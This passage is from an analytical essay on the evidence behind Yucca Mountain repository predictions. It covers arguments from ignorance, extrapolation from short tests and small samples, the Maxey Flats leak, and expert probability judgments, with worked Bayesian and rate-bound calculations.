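Investigators choose their instruments and sampling locations with particular hazards in mind. Their chance of detecting a hazard that nobody has imagined is therefore near zero, and even someone who found traces of it might not recognize them.

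At Maxey Flats, a burial site in Kentucky for low-level radioactive waste, planners assumed that any leaking waste would travel straight down. Ten years after the site opened, investigators discovered plutonium two miles away. As Shrader-Frechette recounts, the waste had moved sideways, through fractures and along the surfaces between rock layers. Better measurements of downward flow would not have revealed that route.

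The probability of detecting an unforeseen hazard is not always zero, because an experiment that imitates real conditions can expose a problem nobody was looking for. The scientists at Argonne who dripped water onto radioactive glass discovered a previously unknown way for particles to escape. Developing several alternative models of Yucca Mountain, as the NRC wanted DOE to do, also helps because each new model gives investigators something else to look for.

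After a good search, most of the remaining risk can come from hazards that nobody has imagined. Suppose that the 10 percent consists of 8 points for hazards on the list and 2 for hazards that nobody has thought of. If a search that would detect 95 percent of the first group and none of the second finds nothing, the total risk is 2.6 percent, and five-sixths of that comes from the unimagined hazards. More work on the listed hazards would barely reduce the total. The 2 points are a guess, because the only evidence for them is how often similar projects have had unpleasant surprises.

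### Philosophers on arguments from ignorance

Most of the literature calls this inference the *argument from ignorance*. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir point out that it has counted as a fallacy since John Locke, which may surprise scientists, who routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence. Even a textbook treatment such as Lander University's *The Appeal to Ignorance* makes exceptions. For example, scientists once concluded after extensive testing that DNA would not crystallize, and the handout does not count their reasoning as fallacious, even though they were wrong.

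In *Arguments from Ignorance*, the logician Walton (1995) distinguished reasonable uses of such arguments from fallacious ones. One of his examples, discussed in *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), starts from the premise that nobody has ever proved the fungicide quintozene harmful to humans. Walton thought such an argument could be plausible even though it has the same form as the fallacy.

*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* describes the usual view that failing to find something is evidence of its absence when people would know about it if it were real. That amounts to a detection probability of 100 percent. A chapter titled *Arguing from Ignorance* divides this requirement into an extensive search and a "closed world," meaning that the body of knowledge searched is complete. An investigator can fail the first by taking too few samples and the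 second by leaving a hazard off the list.

These conditions are too strict if they are all-or-nothing, since a 95 percent search is still valuable evidence despite falling short of certainty. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford treat the strength of the argument as a matter of degree. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), they argued that the textbook fallacies are weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones. In *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (2006), they attributed the weakness to the content of the examples, because widely accepted arguments have the same structure. For example, "Nobody has found a leak in this pipe" is good evidence from a plumber who has just pressure-tested it, but poor evidence from an owner who has never looked.

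*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extended the account to other supposed fallacies, including begging the question, and offered experimental support for it. Experiments can show that people judge arguments roughly as the account predicts, but not that they are right to do so. The case for the account as a standard of good reasoning rests on the probability calculus.

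The philosopher Elliott Sober applied similar reasoning in 2009 to the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" and concluded that it is strictly false but often close enough to the truth. If something's traces would be hard to find, failing to find them is only weak evidence that it is absent. The coelacanth, a large fish, is missing from the fossil record after the age of the dinosaurs, and paleontologists believed it had died out until somebody caught one off South Africa in 1938.

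The slogan seems to come from geology. An 1895 article credits it to the geologist Dugald Bell, who two years later treated a lack of evidence as evidence of absence himself. Some of his colleagues thought that the sea had once covered land where foreign boulders now lie. Bell replied that a sea that high would have left traces all over the country, and that geologists had found hardly any. His argument is consistent with the slogan if the slogan is a warning about traces that are hard to find.

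The philosopher Richard Watson took up the same problem in a 1982 paper, *Absence as Evidence in Geology*. In *Risk Estimation and Expert Judgment*, Shrader-Frechette (1992) quotes his warning that it is a "non sequitur" to infer that something will be absent in the future because it was absent in the past. She adds that geologists also need other evidence, such as evidence of a process that removes rock. A missing layer of rock may never have formed, or it may have eroded away.

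Concluding that there is no hazard because geologists have found no trace of one takes two inferences. The first is that the event never happened, and its strength depends on whether traces would have survived and whether geologists would have found them. The second is that the event will not happen in the future, which could remain in doubt even if a perfect record of the past settled the first.

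An argument from ignorance can be about the burden of proof rather than probability. In an earlier book, Shrader-Frechette accused the courts of arguing from ignorance when they require cancer victims to prove that a nuclear accident caused their illness. A hostile review, Reason's *Nuclear Questions, Unclear Answers*, replied that courts presume defendants innocent and put the burden of proof on the accuser. That is a good defense of the legal rule, but a presumption only determines how a court should rule when the evidence doesn't settle the question. It does not make the accident any less likely to have caused the cancer.

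### Three conditions for confirming a hypothesis

*Burying Uncertainty* sets a far stricter standard than any of these. Shrader-Frechette requires scientists not only to have done every relevant test on every relevant case, but also to have completed all *risky* tests, which are attempts to refute precise predictions, and to know that no representative or risky test remains.

No science could meet the first condition, and knowing that no test remains is even harder, because someone may invent a new one. *Arguing from Ignorance* objects that critics of the argument often rely on "hyperbolical standards for knowledge" that nobody can meet in practice, and this objection applies well to these conditions.

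Shrader-Frechette seems to have seen the difficulty. In the 1994 article, she cites the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's point that scientists can never conclusively confirm most hypotheses by testing every case. Her example of the bears in Muir Woods would also fail the book's standard, since ecologists do not look behind every tree at every hour. They can rule out black bears because bears are large and leave tracks, droppings and claw marks, so a competent search of less than a square mile would almost certainly find signs of one. The same search would be poor evidence that a rare species of beetle was absent.

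In the book, Shrader-Frechette allows conclusions from a thorough search only "for pragmatic reasons," which she contrasts with scientific grounds for accepting a hypothesis. This contrast is hard to maintain. If a good search lowers the probability of a hazard from 10 percent to 0.55 percent, it lowers it for scientists and policymakers alike. Practical considerations enter when someone decides whether 0.55 percent is low enough.

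Her conditions would also rule out her own proposal, a century of surface storage. In defending it, she relies on an NRC statement that fuel can be stored safely at reactors for as long as 100 years, but nobody had run every relevant test on that claim either. Three chapters earlier, her examples of appeals to ignorance include NRC statements that spent fuel can be stored safely until a repository is available.

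Her own wording allows a milder version of the conditions, because she treats "every relevant test on every relevant case" as another way of saying "all representative tests." A sample can be representative without including every case. Scientists could therefore test a representative sample, include some tests that the hypothesis would probably fail if it were false, and actively look for possibilities they had left out. All of these steps raise the detection probability and are feasible in ordinary science.

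Much of her criticism still holds under this weaker standard. She quotes risk assessors who admitted that nobody had measured how much water was infiltrating the mountain and that they had not considered flow through fractures. Yet they predicted releases well below the legal limit and less than one health effect every 1,400 years. A calculation that leaves out fractures cannot detect rapid flow through them, so its reassuring result did not make that hazard any less likely, and relying on it was an appeal to ignorance. The trenches that geologists dug across the faults, however, could give evidence that a hazard was absent, because large displacements would probably have been visible in them.

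### The search for gold

The 1989 mineral survey near Yucca Mountain, in which geologists found very little gold, falls somewhere between these cases. How strongly it counts as evidence against a deposit depends on how likely the geologists were to find one if it was there.

Depth mattered most, because a deposit that reached the surface would probably have left unusual amounts of metal in several samples, whereas one buried under a kilometer of barren rock might have left none. The samples also came from adjoining land, so they were evidence about the repository area only to the extent that the rocks were alike. The result also depended on the geologists' ideas about where gold forms, and the peer reviewers considered models of mineral occurrence very uncertain.

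Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a valuable deposit was 10 percent before the survey, and that a deposit was equally likely to be shallow or deep. If the survey would have detected 90 percent of shallow deposits and 10 percent of deep ones, it had a 50 percent chance of finding a deposit if there was one, and finding nothing lowered the chance of a deposit to 5.3 percent. If extra surface samples raised the detection rate for shallow deposits to 99 percent, finding nothing would lower the chance only to 4.8 percent. If deep tests instead raised the detection rate for deep deposits to 70 percent, finding nothing would lower it to 2.2 percent.

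According to Shrader-Frechette, DOE researchers nevertheless considered deep tests for minerals and petroleum unnecessary and rated the potential for both as low. They may have had good geological reasons to expect no deposits, but that would be an argument for a low *p* and would need its own evidence.

Deep drilling also has drawbacks as a remedy. If a deposit covers a tenth of a square kilometer somewhere under a five-square-kilometer area, a randomly placed hole has a 2 percent chance of hitting it. Ten holes have an 18 percent chance of hitting it at least once, and a 90 percent chance requires 114 holes. Each hole would pierce the rock that DOE was counting on to isolate the waste.

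Geologists can do much better by looking for altered rock as well as ore, because hot water that deposits gold often alters the surrounding rock over a much larger area. If the altered zone covered one square kilometer, ten random holes would have an 89 percent chance of hitting it. The Core Team had few chemical measurements from boreholes, so DOE could probably have learned a lot by analyzing more rock from holes it had already drilled.

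If there is no gold under the mountain today, there will be none in 10,000 years. In that respect, gold is an easier case than a volcano or a high water table, either of which could be absent now and appear within that time.

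## Predicting 10,000 years from short tests and few samples

Even a perfect survey of Yucca Mountain would have described it only as it was at the time, so DOE's scientists had to extrapolate to predict how it would behave over the next 10,000 years. They measured processes, such as metal corrosion and water seepage, and assumed that these would continue. They estimated how often events such as earthquakes had happened and applied the same rates to the future. They also tested rock from a few places and treated the results as true of the whole mountain.

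Each kind of extrapolation can fail in a different way. Corrosion may speed up because the chemistry around the metal changes. An event may be so rare that scientists can learn little about its rate from a long quiet period. Samples may miss the one crack that carries most of the water.

Shrader-Frechette objects to all of these inferences in her 1992 article. She regards poor sampling, untested models and oversimplification as bad science that DOE could have corrected. She thinks only the extrapolation from short tests counts against permanently burying waste at any site.

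### The tests behind the predictions

Shrader-Frechette collected the lengths of the tests from the project's own reports. Researchers had called two studies "long-term," one lasting 304 days and the other nine years. In the 304-day study, which covered less than 0.01 percent of 10,000 years, they heated wafers of the mountain's rock in local groundwater. In the nine-year study, they followed radioactive material from an underground nuclear explosion at the neighboring test site.

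Most tests were shorter than nine years. Experiments typically lasted 6, 11 or 18 months, and some tests of how radioactive material moves in groundwater lasted only two months. Tests of spent fuel and container metal ran for up to three and a half years. The rainfall records covered about 30 years.

Type 304L stainless, the container steel, cracked within a year when researchers exposed it to groundwater and tuff (the mountain's hardened volcanic ash) at 200 °C, the temperature they expected near the waste. DOE still expected its containers to last 300 to 1,000 years. Shrader-Frechette supposes that DOE meant to improve them somehow.

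Others also criticized such predictions. The MIT geologist K. V. Hodges, one of the 14 outside reviewers of the ESSE, wrote that geology explains the past and does not predict the future, and called it "patently absurd" to try to predict the probability of a volcanic disruption over 10,000 years. Naomi Oreskes, then at Dartmouth, said that extrapolating from the short studies "flies in the face of 300 years of geological practice."

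### When a short test is enough

The length of a test does not by itself determine how far ahead anyone can predict. Physicists are confident that plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, though nobody has observed it for that long. More than two million atoms decay every second in a milligram, so counting decays for a few minutes gives a good estimate of the rate, and conditions inside a mountain will not change that rate. Shrader-Frechette relies on the same kind of extrapolation when she warns that iodine-129 has a half-life of 16 million years.

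Geologists who defend long predictions can generalize from this case and argue that people may extrapolate from even a short test if they understand the mechanism. They can also check the prediction against a *natural analogue*, a place where a similar process has gone on for thousands or millions of years. Sweden, for example, plans to put spent fuel in copper containers below the water table, where there is little oxygen. Macfarlane notes that copper occurs in nature as a metal and strongly resists corrosion under those conditions.

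The closest analogue to Yucca Mountain is probably the uranium deposit at Peña Blanca in northern Mexico, which lies in volcanic tuff above the water table in a dry climate. Much of the original uranium oxide there has turned into other minerals, but a good deal of the uranium is still in place. That is encouraging, but geologists can study only the deposits that survived, so analogues tend to make rock look better at holding uranium than it is.

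Shrader-Frechette accepts part of this reply. She writes that extrapolations are more likely to be wrong when people know less about the process involved. Her disagreement with the geologists is therefore mostly about whether anyone understood the processes at Yucca Mountain well enough.

Hodges described the difficulty in terms of *uniformitarianism*, the principle that the processes at work on the earth today also shaped it in the past. Predictions about a repository reverse this reasoning and use the past as a guide to the future. Shrader-Frechette adds that geologists have largely abandoned uniformitarianism "in any precise, predictive sense." But the word can mean either that the laws of physics and chemistry stay the same, which no geologist has abandoned, or that processes go on at the same rates, which is often false. A prediction of corrosion needs only the first claim, along with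 good information about future heat, water and air.

DOE often assumed that information. It concluded that the site would meet the federal standards "if present hydrologic, geologic, and geochemical conditions (as presently understood) persist." This conditional is reasonable, but testing rock or metal cannot show that the condition will hold.

Even in constant conditions, the results of a short test can be consistent with very different long-term outcomes. Suppose a metal loses one micrometer of its surface in four years. If it keeps corroding at that rate, it will lose 2.5 millimeters in 10,000 years. If a protective film builds up, so that the loss grows with the square root of time, it will lose only 0.05 millimeters. A thick container could withstand either loss, but it could still fail if the metal cracked, as the steel did. For the same reason, failing a short test is much stronger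 evidence than passing one. One year was long enough to show that the steel could crack under those conditions, but a year without cracks would have been weak evidence about the next thousand years.

Shrader-Frechette also argues that federal rules require very precise predictions, which geologists cannot make. This argument is weaker, because showing that a site meets a strict limit does not require a precise estimate. An engineer can be sure that a bridge will hold a 10-ton truck without knowing whether it would collapse under 200 tons or 400.

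The water table is a good example. Shrader-Frechette cites an estimate that it could rise by 130 meters if rainfall doubled. The National Academy of Sciences panel that expected no flooding put the rise at no more than 400 feet (about 120 meters). By her account, the waste would lie more than 600 feet (about 180 meters) above the water, so the rise could be 50 percent larger than the panel's figure without flooding the tunnels. She rightly points out that the panel had few data and warned of large uncertainty. But to show that the tunnels might flood, a critic would need a reason to think the error could be that large.

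### How long a quiet record has to be

For earthquakes, floods and other events that come at irregular times, the length of the record matters a great deal. Suppose an event has a constant probability *r* of happening each year, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance that it stays away for *T* years is

(1 − *r*)^*T* ≈ *e*^(−*rT*)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a quiet record, set this chance equal to 5 percent. Then *rT* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is very close to 3, so

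*r* ≈ 3/*T*

Statisticians call this a 95 percent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher than 3/*T*, a record this quiet would turn up less than 5 percent of the time. Over the next 10,000 years, the chance of at least one event is about 10,000 × *r* when that number is small. To keep it below 1 percent, *r* has to be below one in a million, and so *T* has to be about 3 million years:

| Years without an event | Upper bound on the yearly chance | Upper bound on the chance over 10,000 years |
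|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 in 10 | Nearly 100 percent |
| 30 | 1 in 10 | Nearly 100 percent |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 95 percent |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 26 percent |
| 2 million | 1.5 in a million | 1.5 percent |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 percent |

Ten years of observation are too short for this purpose, and so are all the written records in Nevada. The critics are right that no monitoring program could have filled the gap, but geologists can read a much longer record in the rock, which at Yucca Mountain is about 13 million years old. The Core Team reported that it knew of no movement on the Ghost Dance Fault in roughly two million years. That record is long enough to lower the bound to 1.5 percent, provided that any movement would have left a trace that the geologists would have found.

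The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which does not hold for the climate. Lakes filled parts of the Great Basin during the last ice age, and the water table in the area was higher 14,000 years ago. A few decades of steady water levels therefore come from one dry period in a cycle that has included much wetter ones. Shrader-Frechette makes this point well, although she dates the Wisconsin glaciation, when the lakes existed, to two million years ago. It ended only about 11,000 years ago, which strengthens her case.

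Another of her errors matters more. In the 1992 article, she considers a dangerous earthquake or eruption with a yearly probability of one in a million and says that it would be "virtually certain" during the lifetime of the repository. Over 10,000 years, the probability is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1 percent. In her next sentence, she correctly converts the same rate to one in a thousand over 1,000 years. The claim appears again in Shrader-Frechette's book.

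"Lifetime" might mean the period for which the waste is dangerous. She says that plutonium remains dangerous for more than 250,000 years, and the chance of the event over 250,000 years would be 22 percent. The chance would pass 50 percent after about 690,000 years and reach 95 percent only after 3 million. The event would be virtually certain over the life of the iodine-129, but DOE did not have to make predictions for that period. A 1 percent chance of disaster may still be too high, but people who would reject a site where disaster was certain might well accept one where the risk was 1 percent.

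### Two to 29 samples

Shrader-Frechette writes that DOE's researchers drew conclusions about the mountain from 2, 7, 20 or 29 boreholes or pieces of rock. She cites Luther Carter, another writer on nuclear waste, who compared describing a site from several dozen boreholes to describing a large library from several dozen books.

The comparison is apt, but it also shows when a few samples are enough. A few dozen books chosen at random are enough to show that most of a library is in English, but not that it has no book in Icelandic. Similarly, a few samples can be enough to measure a property that varies little from place to place, such as the heat capacity of tuff, the subject of one of the studies Shrader-Frechette cites. They are much less useful for finding rare cracks.

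The bound for quiet years also works for clean samples, with the number of samples *n* in place of *T*. If 29 randomly chosen pieces of rock contain no fast cracks, the share of pieces with such cracks could still be about 10 percent. With 7 clean pieces the share could be 35 percent, and with 2 it could be 78 percent. Ruling out a share of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean samples. Geologists drilled DOE's boreholes where they could get a rig in or expected to learn the most, so the locations were not random.

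Good evidence showed that the rock varied. Researchers looked for infiltrating rainwater at two places on the mountain and found signs of it at only one. *Adsorption*, which is how strongly rock holds on to radioactive material, varied by a factor of at least 10,000 among different kinds of tuff. DOE nevertheless judged that measurements from the southeastern part of the area represented the whole path the water would take.

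A laboratory study at Los Alamos shows how misleading a single sample can be. In *A Review of Research Conducted by Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Fowler and Polzer describe mixing liquid radioactive waste with soil from different depths at the same location in South Carolina. The deeper soil removed more than 90 percent of the dissolved plutonium, but the topsoil increased the amount of dissolved plutonium. Fowler and Polzer concluded that organic substances in the topsoil had dissolved plutonium from the solid part of the waste.

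Some of the Yucca Mountain samples were also unrepresentative in a way that collecting more would not have fixed. To measure adsorption, researchers often crushed the tuff and mixed it with contaminated water. Crushing exposes fresh surfaces to which contaminants can stick, whereas water running down a crack in solid rock touches only the crack's walls. Shrader-Frechette concludes that the tests probably overstated how well the rock would hold back waste.

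She is probably right about the direction of the error. Crushed rock is still sensible for comparing how different elements behave, because it gives results quickly, but it would be a mistake to put those figures into a model of the mountain without correcting them. The title of one study in her footnote mentions "intact tuff," so the researchers did not depend on crushed rock alone.

### Maxey Flats

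Shrader-Frechette's main example of a misleading short test is Maxey Flats, a burial site in Kentucky. Investigators reported plutonium two miles from the site within ten years of its opening. A company buried low-level waste there from 1963 to 1977, in trenches on a flat hilltop. According to the Department of Energy's *Maxey Flats Kentucky Disposal Site Fact Sheet*, the waste included more than 140 pounds of plutonium. Fowler and Polzer write that most of the waste arrived in steel drums, wooden boxes, cardboard boxes or plastic wrapping.

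In Shrader-Frechette's account, the geologist who first assessed the site drilled wells and studied them for only ten days. He found them dry and concluded that water hardly moved through the rock. Other scientists later watched the wells for a year and found water in some of them. Company officials had assured the public that plutonium would take 24,000 years to travel half an inch.

The US Geological Survey's *Hydrogeologic Investigation of the Maxey Flats Radioactive Waste Burial Site* (Zehner, 1983) found that virtually all the groundwater in the bedrock moved through fractures, most of them several feet apart. Ten days was too short because a well that misses the fractures can take months or years to collect a measurable amount of water. In one case, drillers widened a borehole from 6 inches to 12, and the radioactivity in its water rose more than a hundredfold, apparently because the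 wider hole had met a fracture. In 1974, two USGS hydrologists advised that calibrating a model of how waste moved at the site would take several to many years of data.

Zehner's findings support the rest of the story less well. He reports waste in streambed sediment up to 1.5 miles from the site, which is not far short of two miles. But he thought rain had most likely washed contaminated soil off the surface of the burial ground. One of the radionuclides in the sediment had a half-life of 35 days, so it would probably have decayed before it could travel there underground.

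Waste did move sideways through fractures, as Shrader-Frechette says, but much less than two miles. In 1977 workers discovered radioactivity in an empty trench and dug 12 small trenches around it to trace the source. They found cobalt-60 and manganese-54 in a thin bed of cracked sandstone, as far as 270 feet from the nearest trench that could have leaked them. Zehner estimated that they had moved about 50 feet a year. At that speed, they would take more than 200 years to travel two miles.

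Fowler and Polzer summarize studies in which Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scientists named runoff as a major source of the radioactivity, including plutonium, in the site's drainage. Underground, plutonium had moved only a short distance from a burial trench. Researchers for the NRC found evidence that it moved while attached to EDTA, a chemical that binds to metals and keeps them dissolved. Fowler and Polzer concluded that, except perhaps for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that moves with water, nobody had conclusively proved or ruled out that waste had left the site underground.

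Shrader-Frechette's account is also inconsistent about the size of the error in the plutonium predictions. She says they were wrong by six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, but the figures she gives, half an inch in 24,000 years and two miles in ten years, differ by a factor of about 600 million.

She also says that officials chose between two theories of the site. Industry and university geologists held that the waste would stay in place for centuries because the shale let little water through, while government geologists warned about fractures. Officials preferred the first, simpler theory, which "proved dangerously wrong." But the reports she cites for the two theories date from 1975 to 1981, and the company had been burying waste since 1963, so officials did not rely on these reports when they opened the site, though they may have relied on a similar theory.

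The simple theory was also largely right about the shale. Zehner found that the bedrock carried very little water, so rain came in through the clay and crushed shale on top of the trenches faster than it could drain out below, and the trenches filled up. From 1973 to 1979, operators had to pump out about six million gallons of water and boil it off in an evaporator, which released tritium into the air. A longer test of the original wells would have revealed the fractures, but not the leaky covers or the contaminated soil.

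The speed at which waste escaped from Maxey Flats, in Kentucky, is no guide to how fast it might escape from Yucca Mountain. Maxey Flats gets about 44 inches of precipitation a year, more than seven times as much as Yucca Mountain. Its trenches were mostly about 25 feet deep, and nobody designed the packaging to last. Shrader-Frechette acknowledges that the sites differ in geology, storage method and type of waste. The lesson about evidence from wells still applies, because a dry borehole in fractured rock may mean only that the drill missed the cracks, even in a desert.

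### Models of a cracked mountain

The project's modelers knew that the mountain was full of cracks, but many of them represented it as a continuous porous block. According to Shrader-Frechette, they did this because such models were simpler, they had nothing better, and they assumed that most water would move through the solid rock. She calls that assumption highly questionable, and the whole travel-time estimate depended on it.

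Most of the models used some version of Darcy's law, which states that groundwater flows at a rate proportional to the hydraulic gradient, roughly the slope that drives it. Shrader-Frechette objects that the law is an idealization because it treats water as flowing through the entire cross-section of the rock and not just the pores. This objection is weak on its own, since Darcy's law describes average flow and engineers use it successfully for sand and gravel. Her better objection is that the law does not suit flow through separate fractures, where the average can hide the most important path.

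She lists other simplifications, such as assuming that water above the water table moves only straight down, or that the rock delays all radionuclides equally. Some modelers assumed that radioactive material would escape all at once, which usually exaggerates the danger. Others treated properties such as water flow and crack width as independent because they had no data on how these were related. That could well have understated the danger, since the places with the widest cracks may also receive the most water.

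In *Hydrogeology and Framing Questions Having Policy Consequences*, Shrader-Frechette (1997) uses Yucca Mountain and Maxey Flats to argue for at least six criteria that a model should meet if its predictions are to serve public policy. She adds that choosing such a model takes ethical as well as scientific judgment. Judging by the 1992 article, she wants modelers to check their models against field measurements, state how large the errors could be, and sample thoroughly where the rock is varied and the data are thin. She also wants them to admit when no theory is adequate, even if a simple one fits the few facts available.

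These demands are sensible, and only the first cannot be fully met, even in principle. Modelers can check how water moved through the mountain over the past few decades, but not how it will move over the next 10,000 years.

### What later measurements did to the early estimates

In the mid-1990s, the project's scientists had a chance to make such a check. American nuclear tests over the Pacific in the 1950s had produced a pulse of chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine that fell with rain around the world. Scientists from Los Alamos found raised levels of it in rock about 300 meters below the surface of Yucca Mountain. If the chlorine came from the bombs, some water had reached that depth in less than 50 years. Macfarlane writes that water would be infiltrating along such fast paths at more than 80 millimeters a year. The early estimates for the mountain were no higher than 4 millimeters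 a year.

DOE changed its models to include fast paths but also ordered more work to verify the result. Macfarlane reports that academic hydrologists were satisfied with the finding, but her evidence is a statement by some of the scientists who had collected the data, not an independent judgment. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the US Geological Survey then tried to reproduce the result with new samples, and Livermore's measurements showed no sign of chlorine from the bombs. A joint report in 2006 did not resolve the disagreement.

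Chlorine-36 at tunnel depth would show that some fast paths existed, but not that the mountain was wet, because even a small amount of water can travel quickly through cracks. By the travel-time formula, if cracks fill a thousandth of the rock, a flux of only 6 millimeters a year would carry water down 300 meters in 50 years. A small number of boreholes would tend to miss these fast paths, and a model of solid, porous rock would leave them out, so the Los Alamos result, if correct, confirms the critics' worry about sampling.

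The evidence on plutonium moved in the same direction. Early research showed that plutonium hardly dissolves in water, so scientists assumed it would stay close to the waste. Shrader-Frechette warned in 1992 that it might attach to *colloids*, particles small enough to travel with the water, and that this could reverse the conclusions of the assessments. In 1999 researchers reported that colloids had carried plutonium long distances in groundwater at the Nevada Test Site. According to Macfarlane, nobody had yet collected the corresponding data for Yucca Mountain itself.

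As the rock began to look less reliable, DOE came to depend on the metal containers. Macfarlane describes calculations in which the containers supplied more than 99 percent of the site's ability to isolate the waste over 10,000 years, and the geology only 0.1 percent. Without the containers, the dose to people living nearby would reach 500 millirem within 2,000 years of closure, compared with a federal limit of 15 millirem a year. With them, the dose would peak at 800 millirem a year, but only after 200,000 years.

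The prediction for the first 10,000 years therefore came to depend mostly on how slowly a metal corrodes. DOE replaced the steel that had cracked with Alloy 22, which is mainly nickel, chromium and molybdenum, in an outer wall about two centimeters thick. Livermore scientists kept samples of it in hot, salty solutions for more than five years and found that it lost roughly 10 nanometers a year or less. At that rate, the wall would lose at most about a tenth of a millimeter in 10,000 years, and half of it would be left even if the true rate were 100 times higher.

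The five-year corrosion tests are a much better basis for a prediction than the tests Shrader-Frechette criticized in 1992, because chemists understand why the alloy corrodes slowly. A thin film of oxide forms on its surface and protects the metal underneath. Corrosion is so slow relative to the thickness of the container wall that errors in the measured rate hardly matter. The main danger is that the film breaks down in one spot and a pit or crack goes through the wall, even though the rest of the metal is almost untouched. Researchers working for Nevada showed that some hot, concentrated solutions could attack the alloy quickly, and DOE replied that such solutions would not form in the tunnels. Settling that dispute requires knowledge of the water, salts and heat around the containers, so the prediction is still subject to the uncertainties about the mountain.

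Natural analogues are little help in predicting how long Alloy 22 will last. Copper has survived in the ground for millions of years, but manufacturers have made Alloy 22 only since the 1980s.

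## Expert probabilities presented as measured facts

When DOE had neither a useful test nor a long enough record, it asked specialists how likely something was and used their answers in its calculations. A specialist's estimate of "1 in 1,000" looks the same on the page as a measured failure rate. Shrader-Frechette objects that DOE let readers mistake these estimates for measurements, and she later made a similar criticism of the National Academy of Sciences.

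### Three kinds of probability

An *observed frequency* is a count of how often something has happened. If operators tried to start a certain type of pump 1,000 times and it failed 20 times, its observed failure rate is 2 percent.

A *model probability* is calculated from assumptions. Suppose a plant has two of these pumps and is in danger only if both fail. An engineer who assumes that they fail independently multiplies 2 percent by 2 percent and gets 0.04 percent, a figure that nobody has observed.

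A *subjective probability* is a number for how strongly a person believes something. An engineer may be 90 percent sure that two pumps fail independently, and think there is a 10 percent chance that they share a defect that makes one fail whenever the other does.

The engineer's overall probability of losing both pumps mixes all three kinds:

0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0024

The estimated risk is 0.24 percent, and about 85 percent of that comes from the possibility of a shared defect. An engineer who was 99 percent sure that the pumps were independent would get 0.06 percent from the same records. The change of opinion alone cuts the estimate to a quarter, and a reader who saw only the final figure would not know this.

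Shrader-Frechette warns against treating probabilities as frequencies. A new technology may have a clean record only because it has not been used for long, and she notes that the two are sure to agree only as the period of observation approaches infinity. Her claim in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts* (1995) that "virtually no risk probabilities reflect actual frequencies" is too strong, since car insurers base their premiums on millions of accidents. But it is close to the truth for repositories, because none has operated for 10,000 years.

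She also argues that nobody can completely separate "actual" risks from "perceived" ones, because experts too see risks through their own models and assumptions. She is not a relativist, since she accepts that accident data can show one estimate to be better than another. The important question is therefore how much of a given estimate came from data.

### "Subjective" judgments in an "objective" evaluation

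According to Shrader-Frechette, the 1992 site suitability evaluation repeatedly acknowledges that subjective judgments played a "significant" and "critical" role. It also describes itself as an "unbiased and objective presentation of information," and she asks how both statements could be true.

They could both be true if "objective" means fair. A doctor can fairly describe the evidence for and against an operation and still have to use judgment in recommending it. John Bell, the health physicist who had asked what "significant" releases meant, raised a better objection. If the authors had settled some of the data subjectively, he asked, why couldn't they just as well have found the site unsuitable? To answer him, they would have had to show which evidence had persuaded them and how much difference it had made.

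When reviewers questioned their uncertain geological data and models of the site, DOE officials sometimes replied that the evidence was enough to create "considerable, if not complete, confidence in the minds of responsible investigators." This reply includes no reasons for that confidence. In other replies, officials appealed only to their "professional judgment" or "technical judgment."

Shrader-Frechette accepts that scientists often have to rely on authorities. She considers this reasonable if the experts agree, if others can test their claims, and if their opinion does not replace evidence. The last condition is the most useful here because DOE could have measured some of the things its experts were guessing about, such as how much water was seeping into the mountain, though not others, such as earthquakes over the next 10,000 years.

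She also counts five of the 14 outside reviewers as doubting that the evaluation was objective. Walter Arabasz signed a statement that it was not. T. Webb did not sign the form. Marco Einaudi, David Kreamer and W. G. Pariseau made their approval conditional on the revisions they had requested. She concludes that "several" reviewers thought even the final version was biased, but her evidence shows only Arabasz taking that position. Webb may have had another reason for not signing, and the other three may have been satisfied once they saw the changes.

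### How many reviewers signed the warning

The reviewers' joint statement, the "Consensus Position," is the most important document in her case. They wrote that many aspects of the site's suitability were not well suited to quantitative risk assessment. They added that any projection of future volcanic activity, fault movement or mineral values would involve substantial uncertainties that "cannot be quantified using standard statistical methods."

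Shrader-Frechette gives different accounts of how many of the 14 endorsed the warning. In the book, she attributes it to all 14. In the 1995 article and in *Academy Recommendations on the Proposed Yucca Mountain Waste Repository* (1997), she writes that they gave it "unanimously." But in *Science versus educated guessing* (1996), she reports that nine of the 14 signed.

An exact count is usually more trustworthy than the word "unanimously," especially when the lower number weakens the writer's own case. But nine could be the number of reviewers who approved the evaluation on the other form. If five of the 14 refused, withheld or qualified their approval, the other nine approved it outright, and she may have confused the two sets of signatures. Either way, at least nine reviewers supported the warning, and she mentions nobody who opposed it.

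The statement is also narrower than she sometimes suggests. Standard statistical methods estimate a probability from a reasonably large number of similar cases, and the reviewers were right that geologists did not have enough eruptions for that. That doesn't rule out specialists giving a number for how likely they thought an eruption was, as long as they made clear what kind of number it was. Still, the reviewers' doubts about quantitative risk assessment were a serious problem for DOE, which planned to base its case for the site on such assessments.

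In the book, Shrader-Frechette praises some assessors for admitting there were "no good probabilities of volcanism at Yucca Mountain" because there had been so few eruptions. Four years after the reviewers' warning, DOE nonetheless had an estimate of that probability.

### Ten experts and eight volcanoes

Geomatrix Consultants completed the volcanic hazard study for DOE in 1996 using *expert elicitation*, a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. Ten volcano specialists attended workshops, visited the site and then worked through the problem in separate interviews. Most came from universities or the US Geological Survey. One of the ten, Bruce Crowe of Los Alamos, had produced many of the project's earlier estimates.

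The experts had little data. Eight small volcanoes had formed within about 50 kilometers of the site in roughly the past million years, and even the number of volcanic events was a matter of opinion. Five of the volcanoes stand in Crater Flat, just west of Yucca Mountain, and are all about a million years old, so they might have formed in one event or five. Two others stand close together farther north and might also count as one event or two. A geologist could therefore count anywhere from three to eight events.

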